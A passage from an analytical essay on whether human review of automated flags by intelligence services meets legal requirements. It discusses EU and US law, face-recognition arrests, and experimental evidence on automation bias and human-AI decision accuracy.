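A second difficulty arises when the analyst sees only a summary. For example, the language model turned four hundred messages into a two-page report on the traveller. An analyst who reads only the report can notice a contradiction or a weak argument, but cannot notice that the model took a joke for a threat. Such a review fails the requirement of access to the data, however long it takes. Yet a strict reading of the ICO's guidance for police, which refers to "all the available input and output data", would oblige the analyst to read all four hundred messages, leaving little reason to use the model.

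A workable rule would require the analyst to open every message the report relies on and search the rest for anything in the man's favour. The CJEU offers some support for this search, since it required the criteria for passenger data to include exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances.

Intelligence officers also rely on summaries by colleagues, and nobody thinks this makes their decisions automated. The law can justify treating a colleague's summary differently from a model's because the colleague is a person who assessed the messages, can answer questions and can be held to account. But the colleague's summary may be less accurate. A service that replaced the model's summaries with a tired analyst's notes would find it easier to comply with the rule but might make more mistakes.

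The usual remedy for doubts about one reviewer is to add another. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects, with a procedure for resolving disagreements. How much this helps depends on why the first reviewer fails. Suppose each of two analysts wrongly approves 20 of every 100 false flags. If their errors come from unrelated lapses of attention, only about four false flags will get past both. But if they err because the file omits the flagged person's employer, all 20 will, since both analysts are reading the same incomplete file. The second analyst is also likely to be less careful after seeing that a colleague has approved the case.

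### Approved systems and AI checkers

A minister who approves a tool has not reviewed the case of a traveller it flags, even if the minister studied the tool for months. The ICO says that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. The same reasoning applies to approving a system.

An intelligence service could use an argument from the ICO's draft. When a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO regards the shop as having made the decision. A service might say that an official decided to bar everyone on a watch list and that the software merely applies that decision. This is fairly convincing if the official assessed each person before adding the name, but not if the software scores passengers, because then nobody has decided anything about the individual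 passenger. Even with a watch list, someone has to establish that the passenger is the person on it. The CJEU required individual review of matches against both databases and criteria.

The newest case is a second AI model that checks the first. However good it is, it cannot satisfy a requirement of review "by non-automated means". A model cannot be answerable for refusing someone entry, and its review does not mean that a person has considered the case. If accuracy were the rule's only purpose, there would be a good case for accepting such models, and excluding them may come to seem perverse if they make fewer mistakes than analysts, as they already may in some tasks.

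A checking model could still improve the human review. Suppose it removes nine in ten of the 191 false flags in the queue and keeps eight of the nine correct ones. The analyst then has about 27 flags to review instead of 200, which allows almost eighteen minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. However, the model also removes the flag on one courier who might otherwise have been caught. The analyst may also trust the remaining flags too much because two systems now agree on them. Some added trust is justified, since about three in ten are correct, compared with fewer than one in twenty before.

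Letting the model write the analyst's reasons is harder to justify. It could produce a careful paragraph for every flag, with references to the file, and the analyst would only have to sign. An inspector would then see thorough records even if the analyst had never opened the file. The record should therefore show what the analyst opened and changed, as well as the final text.

### When review is itself an intrusion

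These demands make the analyst look more closely at the person, which surveillance law treats as a harm. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights described four stages of bulk interception: the service collects communications, software applies search terms to them, analysts examine what the software selects, and the service keeps the results and uses or shares them. The court held that interference with private life increases as the process advances, and that safeguards matter most at the end, when a service analyses information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of communications. It found a violation partly because no independent body had authorised Britain's bulk interception at the outset.

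Human review is thus a safeguard under one body of law but a danger under another. To protect innocent people flagged by the software from a wrongful refusal, analysts have to go through those people's bookings, telephone records and perhaps messages. Analysts learn more about them when the review is better.

The same conflict appears within the passenger data ruling. The CJEU noted that incorrect hits lead to "a careful analysis" of the data on the people wrongly flagged when it assessed how serious the interference was. It also relied on that analysis to assess whether the system was suitable for its purpose. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has noticed something similar in ordinary administration, where a request for more information may itself significantly affect the person.

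When the alternative is an adverse measure, human review is the less harmful option. A traveller would surely rather have a stranger read his bookings than be turned away at the airport. But this doesn't justify examining people about whom the service would otherwise have done nothing, and perhaps the service should delete a flag that is too weak to act on. The CJEU lent some support to this view when it required regular revision of the criteria to reduce false positives, which also reduces the number of people whose data is reviewed.

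An analyst can also keep the intrusion small by starting with the least private information that might settle the matter, such as the man's employer, and opening his messages only if doubt remains. The EDPS recommends interfaces that mask sensitive data unless the reviewer strictly needs them. Masking can hide the fact that would clear him, as can the anonymous patterns in the French procedure. Revealing information in steps mostly avoids this, provided that the analyst can always take the next step before sending a report.

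A more radical reply is that courts overrate the difference between human and machine examination. The distinction made sense when software only matched search terms and discarded everything else. But a language model that reads all of a man's messages and writes two pages about his finances and friendships has already done much of what people fear from an analyst, and its report can be copied and kept. If that is a serious intrusion, an analyst who then reads the messages adds less to it than the four stages suggest. This argument is persuasive for people the model writes about, but an analyst still adds to the intrusion, because a person may recognise a neighbour, remember what they read or gossip about it.

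The conflict is mild when the analyst reviews data the service already holds. It becomes more serious when those data cannot settle the case, because the analyst must then either drop the flag or collect more information about someone who is probably innocent.

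## Independent verification as a different requirement

Independent verification means confirming an automated result with evidence that does not come from the same system, so it requires a service to look beyond the data it already holds. A rule that a person must make the decision does not impose that duty. Debates about human oversight often treat the two requirements as one, although a service can meet either without meeting the other.

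### Two versions of the traveller case

Suppose the analyst spends an hour on the traveller's file, decides that he resembles known couriers too closely for chance, and writes out the reasons. A person has clearly made the decision, but every fact in those reasons came from records that the software had already processed, and the analyst has still mistaken a member of cabin crew for a courier.

Suppose that nobody opens the file. After flagging the man, the software searches a separate register of suspicious transactions and finds that a bank clerk, who knew nothing about his travel, reported him for depositing €40,000 in cash the day after each of three trips. The software adds the clerk's reports to its own result and sends everything to the border police. The case against him is now much stronger and rests partly on what a person saw, but no human has decided anything.

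The second version is probably more accurate, but nobody at the service could explain why it reported the man.

Sole-basis rules do not always make clear whether they require human involvement or additional evidence. The European data protection rules concern whether the processing was automated, and regulators have read them as requiring a person's involvement. Article 36 of the 2026 Dutch bill concerns the basis for a measure, which sounds more like a requirement for evidence. Careful reading produces a judgement but no new evidence, and the article does not specify whether that judgement counts as a further basis.

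### The American rule of 1988

The clearest verification rule comes from American welfare administration. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 regulates agencies that compare computer files to find, for example, people who draw benefits while hiding income. As the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains, an agency must verify the results of a match before it stops, reduces or denies a payment or takes another adverse action.

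The Act, part of section 552a in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, defines verification as investigating and confirming the specific information on which the agency wants to act. When the information concerns money, the agency must check the amount, when the person had it, and whether they had access to it for their own use. If a match turns up $9,000 in the account of a woman on income support, it is not enough for the bank to confirm the balance, because the money may belong to her mother.

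The agency must also send the person its findings and tell her that she can contest them. It must then wait until her time to respond runs out, which is 30 days if the benefit programme sets no other period. The Act lets an agency skip independent verification for basic data about benefits that another agency has paid, if its data integrity board has high confidence in the data. An agency may also act before the response period ends if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

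These provisions do not require a human to make the final decision, although Congress in 1988 probably assumed that people would carry out the investigation. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies interpreted the Act's scope differently, partly because of unclear guidance.

A notice and 30 days to reply would probably have protected the flagged traveller, who could have sent a letter from his airline. But the Act excludes matches for foreign counterintelligence and matches that produce background checks for federal staff's security clearances. Even without the exclusion, he would have struggled to rely on the Act, because it mainly covers benefits and federal personnel records, and the Privacy Act, which it is part of, protects only American citizens and permanent residents.

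The same rule would also need some redrafting to apply to intelligence. A benefits match usually produces a fact that someone can check, but the flag on the traveller is an inference from true facts. A service could telephone the airline, confirm every booking and claim to have verified the information. The redrafted rule would have to require outside evidence that bears on whether the traveller is a courier. The drafters of the 1988 Act saw a similar problem when they asked whose money was in the account.

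### The clause on airline passenger data

American authorities have accepted a sole-basis rule for one kind of security data, passenger name records. Article 7 of the European Union's (2012) agreement with the United States bars significant adverse actions affecting people's legal interests if the decision rests solely on automated processing and use of these records. The Department of Homeland Security, which receives the records, must therefore have some further basis for such actions.

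The clause does not specify whether the additional element must be a person or a piece of evidence. It also contains no standard for human review like the one the EU's Court of Justice later set for Europe's own passenger data. The department could argue that a foreign visitor has no legal interest in being admitted, or that a match between a booking and a watch list is based on more than the booking. Joint reviews in 2013 and 2015 found that the department was complying with the agreement as a whole.

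A recital to the agreement describes passenger records as giving information that "cannot be obtained by other means". This is true only of identifying a traveller in the first place, so it does not rule out independent verification. A traveller might have gone unnoticed without his bookings, but once the software has picked him out, an officer can verify the result by, for example, asking about his occupation.

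The EU and the United States are negotiating another agreement, on biometric and other data, that would help preserve visa-free travel. According to heise online's *US algorithms as border guards*, a draft forbids decisions made solely by algorithms if they have significant negative consequences, unless American law authorises them. The 2012 clause has no such exception. Digital Watch's *EU–US draft data pact allows automated decisions on travellers* reports that people could request human intervention. However, an officer who reviewed the same data would not have verified anything. The exchange would begin with automated queries. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned of profiling based on social media and discrimination based on political opinion.

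### What American intelligence policy requires

For a time, American policy protected the traveller more directly. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied President Biden's October memorandum on AI, prohibited agencies from using AI to make the final determination on anyone's entry into the United States. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. An officer who received such a report would have known that it had not been verified, but the framework did not require anyone to verify it.

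The framework presumed that AI was "high impact" if it significantly influenced whether an agency classified someone as a suspected terrorist for purposes such as entry or employment. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance on its results and ensure "appropriate" human consideration.

President Trump replaced this policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance must include the framework, because its stated purpose was to carry out part of Biden's memorandum. The new memorandum omits the ban on automated entry decisions and the duty to warn readers. It makes agency heads and commanders accountable for ensuring that AI use respects the Constitution and the laws that protect American citizens'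 privacy.

Two assessments of the change differ mainly on whether this is enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, describes a model that combines speed with safeguards and holds the people who already have authority accountable. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to protect rights. The objection is the stronger point for someone in the traveller's position, because an agency head who answers for thousands of flags has not checked that traveller's flag.

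The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, and ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues. Agencies must then revise their own rules to match.

The ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets out the most specific of those rules on human judgement in its directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to review, challenge and reject its findings "when appropriate". Like Britain's opportunity test, this allows analysts to question the findings but does not require them to. Recipients must be told when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it.

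The directive's legal status is unclear because it tells agencies to adopt the restrictions in the framework that Trump rescinded. Its own provisions on staff probably survive until someone revises them, because the memorandum separately orders agencies to update their existing policies, which would be unnecessary if those policies had already lapsed. However, one could argue that the whole directive was "associated guidance" and was rescinded with the framework.

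The directive also makes the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* a minimum safeguard. The principles commit agencies to tempering technological guidance with human judgement, especially when an action could deprive people of civil liberties. Where relevant, AI tools must let analysts follow the general standards for analysis, which require them to describe the quality of their sources and distinguish evidence from judgement. Analysts can meet all of these requirements while relying on a single source.

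The Senate intelligence committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 comes slightly closer to requiring verification. The committee approved an amendment to mark all AI outputs visibly, "prompting additional validation where appropriate", according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The user would still judge when validation was appropriate.

### Police arrests after face recognition

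American police have worked with rules of this kind for years, and their records are far more open than those of intelligence services. Face recognition software compares a picture, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photographs and returns those that look most similar. Many departments tell officers to treat a match as a lead and not to make an arrest on the match alone.

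In January 2025 The Washington Post published an investigation based on documents from 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of the software. The Post found that 15 of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated internal policies that required officers to corroborate such leads. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

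The Post also identified at least eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a match. All eight cases eventually collapsed. Officers could probably have cleared most of them before the arrests through basic work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos.

These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the reporters could examine only departments that kept good records, which most do not, and some of the people arrested without other evidence may have been guilty. But the findings are strong evidence that a human decision does not ensure independent verification. A human decided to make every one of these arrests, usually under a written rule that called for more evidence, yet in 15 of the 23 departments police sometimes did not look for it.

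The case of Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis shows how a detective can appear to comply with a sole-basis rule. The city's policy described matches as "nonscientific" and said officers should not use them as the sole basis for any decision. After the software produced Gatlin's picture, a detective showed it with other photographs to an assault victim who remembered the attack poorly. The victim picked Gatlin, who spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

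A witness who picks out the matched suspect does not independently confirm the match. The software has searched a huge collection of faces for the one most like the culprit's, and the witness then sees that face beside a few others that look less like the culprit. Both the software and the witness will therefore tend to pick an innocent man who looks like the culprit. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition match and an identification by the victim, although he was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

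Detroit has gone furthest in dealing with this. Its chief of police, James Craig, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people at least 95 per cent of the time if officers used it alone. That January, his department had arrested Robert Williams after a match and a photo line-up in which the person who picked him out had seen only the security video. In 2023, after another wrongful arrest, Craig's successor blamed poor detective work, not the software. Under a June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a match and a line-up that directly follows from it. They also agreed to audit earlier cases in which they had used the software to obtain arrest warrants.

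The Detroit rule is better than the usual formula because it specifies a kind of evidence that does not count as independent. Drafters of intelligence law could likewise specify that a partner agency's flag based on the same telephone records, or a second model's opinion on the same file, is not independent.

### When there is no second source

Intelligence officers have a serious objection to any such rule. If it is strict, it might force a service to ignore the best evidence it will ever get. A detective usually starts with a crime that has a place, a time and often a victim, but a service trying to prevent an attack may have one intercepted call or one informant, and asking around could warn the suspect. Under American guidance on terrorist watch lists from 2013, which The Intercept published in 2014, agencies were not to discount information automatically because it came from a single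 source.

The Iraq war weakens the case for acting on one source when no second is available. American claims about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on a German intelligence informant known as Curveball, who had invented his story. The lack of a second source should have made officials less confident and more reluctant to take actions they could not reverse.

The same reasoning suggests limiting the measure when a service has only a flag. The border police could question the traveller and search his luggage, but refuse him entry only if they found other evidence. In the earlier example, the software flags about 1,000 innocent travellers and 45 couriers. Questioning each of them for fifteen minutes would take officers about 260 hours. Suppose this clears 95% of the innocent travellers and 5% of the couriers. About 50 innocent travellers and 43 couriers would remain,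 so nearly half of the remaining suspects would be couriers, compared with one in twenty-three before.

This approach has drawbacks. Two couriers talk their way through, and the others learn that the authorities are interested in them. Nearly a thousand innocent people lose some time, which is tolerable once but less so for cabin crew whom officers stop on every trip. The service could reduce that burden by recording why it cleared someone, so that the same pattern does not get that person flagged again a month later.

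Limiting the severity of a measure works least well when only a severe one would prevent the harm, for instance when the software flags a passenger as a possible bomber an hour before departure. Letting him board while someone looks for evidence would be reckless if the flag is at all reliable. But the authorities can also limit how long a measure lasts. They could keep him off that flight and let the restriction lapse after a day unless they found evidence from outside the system. An innocent passenger would still miss his flight, but he could fly once the restriction lapsed without having to prove his innocence.

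## How people decide when a machine has already answered

A service can decide how much evidence it requires before anyone refuses a traveller entry, but it still relies on analysts to notice which flags are wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it, can lead them to pass innocent travellers' names to the border police. They may also dismiss correct flags and let couriers enter because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement despite good evidence that the software is more reliable.

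Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as providing the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but was far from eliminating it.

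### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment on security judgements, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults who were not security professionals, in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

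In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied both the adviser and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. A short introduction to AI might therefore make analysts more trusting, though the experiment did not test the effect of training.

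Changing an answer can be reasonable. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, especially from a well-tested system. The 23 per cent therefore measures how readily people deferred, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, is more informative about error. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, anyone who looked carefully could check the advice against the picture. When the algorithm's advice was wrong in these rounds, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent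 for the comparison group, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been tested as when it was still in testing, a distinction that the comparison group largely ignored.

Military education may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading because it counts people who did not change their answer after correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include those who had been right from the start.

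Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may make people look more independent than they would be at work. An analyst opens a traveller's file because the software has already flagged him. The radiologists saw the suggestion while they read, and they followed wrong advice far more often. The tasks are too different to prove that the order was responsible, but the possibility is a reason not to apply the cadets' 8 per cent to analysts reviewing flagged files.

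### Professionals and language models

Professionals doing their own job seem to resist bad advice better than the public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did work that resembled their own, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. The survey explains that online workers gain by finishing quickly and have little reason to check, but an analyst with hundreds of flags to clear also gains by finishing quickly.

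In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, expertise did not stop professionals from following discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality or from one that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants were equally likely to follow either program, even though the researchers had told them which one they had.

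Inattention may not explain this, since the discriminatory program was somewhat more accurate and participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. An intelligence service that warns analysts about a tool's weakness should therefore also tell them what to do about it.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to intelligence analysis. It involved 29 serving German soldiers, recruited mainly from a master's programme in intelligence, who had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles. Fourteen could use a tool based on a language model, which answered questions and summarised articles, while the other 15 had only a keyword search. Seven experienced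 analysts wrote the reference answers without a time limit. The soldiers with the tool scored about six and a half points higher on average. They gained clearly on questions with factual answers, but the tool made no significant difference on questions that required an argument.

The test included two trick questions, and the tool got both wrong. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, when none had. The soldiers who used the tool still scored higher than the others on 20 of the 21 questions. Those 20 must include at least one of the trick questions, so some of the soldiers did not accept the tool's answer to it.

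Language models can also cite their sources, which ought to make errors easier to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this on 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, saw the model's answers with their sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and changing 23 right ones to wrong ones.

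In 48 cases, a physician who had been right saw a wrong answer from the model. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the physicians' opinions of the sources, so the sources may not have caused the difference. But the result is worrying, because an analyst who has an AI-written report on the traveller and opens only the messages it cites may become more confident in a wrong conclusion if one of them happens to fit. This is a further reason to search the other messages.

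*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative. It offers no experimental evidence for this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI favourably. The finding on effort supports the earlier advice to let analysts reject a flag with one line of text.

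Evidence from real medical care is encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a language model's assessment of the patient before the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians who did not receive one, whereas the notes should have differed if physicians had copied the assessment. This suggests that people dealing with real patients keep thinking for themselves. It does not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment, because the comparison covered the notes as a whole. An intelligence analyst also has less information than a physician, who can ask the patient.

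### When the software is the better judge

Experiments with planted errors show how people handle bad advice, but a service also needs to know whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. On average, people did better with AI than without it by 0.64. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23, and by 0.27 when the task was to choose between fixed options, as an analyst does with a flag.

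Combining people with software beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better at the task, but did worse than the software alone by 0.54 where the software was better. One experiment in the analysis included both situations. The software was right 73 per cent of the time, both when spotting fake hotel reviews and when classifying birds. People judged about 55 per cent of the reviews correctly on their own and 69 per cent with the software, so the software alone was more accurate. They classified 81 per cent of the birds correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the software.

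Newer results are mostly similar. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, AI improved people's performance by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. An exception is *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people who managed stock with a language model's help beat the better of the two by about 10 per cent.

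If the software judges the same file better than the analyst does, these findings suggest that the analyst's review will usually make the decision less accurate. The case for requiring a review then rests on the rule's other purposes, such as accountability and dignity.

However, an analyst can look beyond the file the software used and find out what the traveller does for a living. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work in some way, though they warn that this comparison cannot establish the cause. A service whose software outperforms its analysts should probably have them look for facts the software did not have, rather than repeat its assessment.

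A single accuracy score also does not show who bears the errors. An analyst who only reviews flags cannot add anyone to the list, so even a poor reviewer reduces the number of innocent people turned away. An analyst who tossed a coin would clear half of the innocent people flagged, but also half of the couriers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many wrongful refusals one would accept to stop a courier, which cannot be determined by meta-analysis.

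Analysts might learn when to distrust the software if they found out how their cases ended. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten had included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Where people had the AI's explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better than either alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Intelligence analysts are badly placed to get this feedback, because if the border police turn the traveller away, nobody may ever establish whether he was a courier.

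### Five thousand flags in a day

In the earlier example, 50 of the million travellers were couriers. Suppose instead that only 20 are a real concern, and that the software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other travellers. It then flags 18 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly. The software has classified 99.5 per cent of all travellers correctly, but a flagged traveller has less than a one in 250 chance of being a real concern.

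Ten analysts working eight hours have about 57 seconds for each of the 5,018 flags. That is enough time to notice that a birth date doesn't match, but hardly enough to phone an airline. Spending ten minutes on each flag would require more than a hundred analysts.

Suppose the ten analysts nevertheless clear 95 per cent of the false flags and keep every true one. That would spare about 4,750 innocent people. But about 250 false flags would remain alongside 18 true ones, so a border force that refused everyone left on the list would be wrong about fourteen times in fifteen. If the analysts cleared only 80 per cent, 1,000 false flags would remain.

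The remaining 268 flags are few enough to investigate properly. On a second day, the same ten analysts could spend about 18 minutes on each and look for evidence outside the file. This is the better use of a quick first review, provided that nobody treats a flag that passes it as grounds for an adverse measure. It does not help when the decision cannot wait for a second day, for example because the person lands in the morning.

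The assumption that analysts keep every true flag was also generous. Each analyst sees about 500 flags, and on average fewer than two are true. An analyst who rejected them all without reading them would be right 99.6 per cent of the time and catch nobody. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate. But here almost all the flags are false, and analysts who have dismissed 300 of them in a morning may dismiss a true one out of habit.

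### What an override rate shows

The override rate in this example is about 95 per cent, and it would be 100 per cent for the analyst who rejects everything. A high rate, such as the five in six for European passenger data, therefore does not prove that reviewers reject the right cases.

Accurate software and careless review can both produce a low rate, but their consequences for innocent people are very different. The table compares two invented services that each review 1,000 flags. Service A has accurate software and careful analysts, while Service B has poor software and analysts who occasionally reject a flag more or less at random.

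| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 980 | 600 |
| False flags | 20 | 400 |
| True flags rejected | 2 | 12 |
| False flags rejected | 18 | 8 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Innocent people reported | 2 | 392 |

The rate at which analysts reject the software's flags becomes useful once an inspector has an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. If about 40 per cent of service B's flags are false and its analysts reject only 2 per cent of all flags, they must be missing most of the false ones.

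Comparing how often analysts reject flags also helps, as long as the service distributes the flags at random. If one analyst rejects 40 per cent and a colleague 2 per cent of similar cases, at least one of them is making many mistakes. But analysts who reject more flags are not necessarily more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk predictions, cites a study in which judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time and others in which they often overrode them. It also cites a study in which only some of the judges outperformed the algorithm.

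The rate at which analysts accept or reject documents works worst for AI-written reports. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a language model's output can be partly correct. An analyst who fixes a date in a two-page report but overlooks a mistranslated threat has changed the output without correcting the error that matters. An inspector would instead have to count the errors analysts found and missed.

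### Planted cases and first judgements

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that without a stable right answer, it is hard to tell whether the software unduly influenced the reviewer. A service can avoid this problem by testing its analysts on cases whose answers it already knows.

Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their X-ray screens. An intelligence service could test its analysts by adding invented travellers to the queue, including false cases, whose files clear them, and true cases, who should go forward. In a test with 50 of each, service A's analysts would reject about 45 of the false cases and nearly none of the true ones, while service B's would reject one of each. The test needs both kinds because an analyst could otherwise pass by rejecting everything. Analysts should know that the queue contains invented cases but not which they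 are, and the service must remove these cases before any report leaves the service.

The test's value depends on how the invented files are written. If the innocent travellers all have the wrong birth date, analysts will do well without having learned to question a suspicious pattern. The service should also place some of the facts that clear a traveller outside the file, for example in an employment register, to see whether analysts ever look there. Ten analysts who each received two planted cases a day would complete 100 in a week, which would add little to their normal load of 500 flags.

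Planted cases could also give analysts the feedback that real cases lack. An analyst who wrongly rejected a flag on a planted courier in the morning could find out that afternoon and learn from the mistake.

Recording an analyst's opinion before the software's flag is visible tests whether the flag itself changes the analyst's mind. The analyst reads a file and records an opinion, then sees the flag and may revise the opinion. Horowitz and Kahn used this method with aircraft, and Chanda and colleagues used it with physicians. If the analyst often moves from "no concern" to "concern" without naming any new fact, the software is supplying the conclusion.

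Asking analysts to write down their own opinion before they see the software's result works only if they do not already know that it has flagged the person. A service would have to mix flagged files with unflagged ones, which means reading about people whom nobody suspects. Using invented or long-closed files would avoid most of that intrusion. The method also takes longer, so it suits a sample better than the whole queue. It may also change the behaviour it measures, since people who have written down an opinion tend to defend it, though this could be an advantage in ordinary work.

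Asking analysts how carefully they review would take far fewer resources, but their answers may be wrong. MIT News describes a study of people who used AI to judge whether news was accurate. About a quarter felt they were getting better at it while their performance declined, and the researchers classed a fifth as having shifted from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine have argued that human oversight should itself have to pass tests. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when given an explanation of the algorithm.

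### Real analysts and real consequences

Very little of this evidence comes from people who do the job. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested whether 32 US government intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones. Half an hour of training raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent. The study shows that researchers can run controlled experiments on serving analysts, but it did not measure how analysts treat flags, because they had no machine's answer to accept or reject.

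Each of the other experiments differs from intelligence work in an important way. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course grade, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. The German soldiers worked from published news, not intercepted messages in which a speaker may be lying or using a code. The questions in the medical studies had correct answers that the researchers knew. None of these experiments reproduced a queue with hundreds of false flags for every true one. The aircraft advice was right or wrong at random, and the radiologists' software was right in most cases.

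It is hard to tell which way these differences would shift the results. Real consequences might make analysts more careful than volunteers in a survey. They might also add to the pressure to pass flags on, which would look like automation bias in the records even if the analyst did not believe the flag. Chanda and colleagues also used Llama 4 Scout, an open model, and better models now exist. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer might find the remaining ones harder to recognise.

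## Exceptions, secrecy and enforcement

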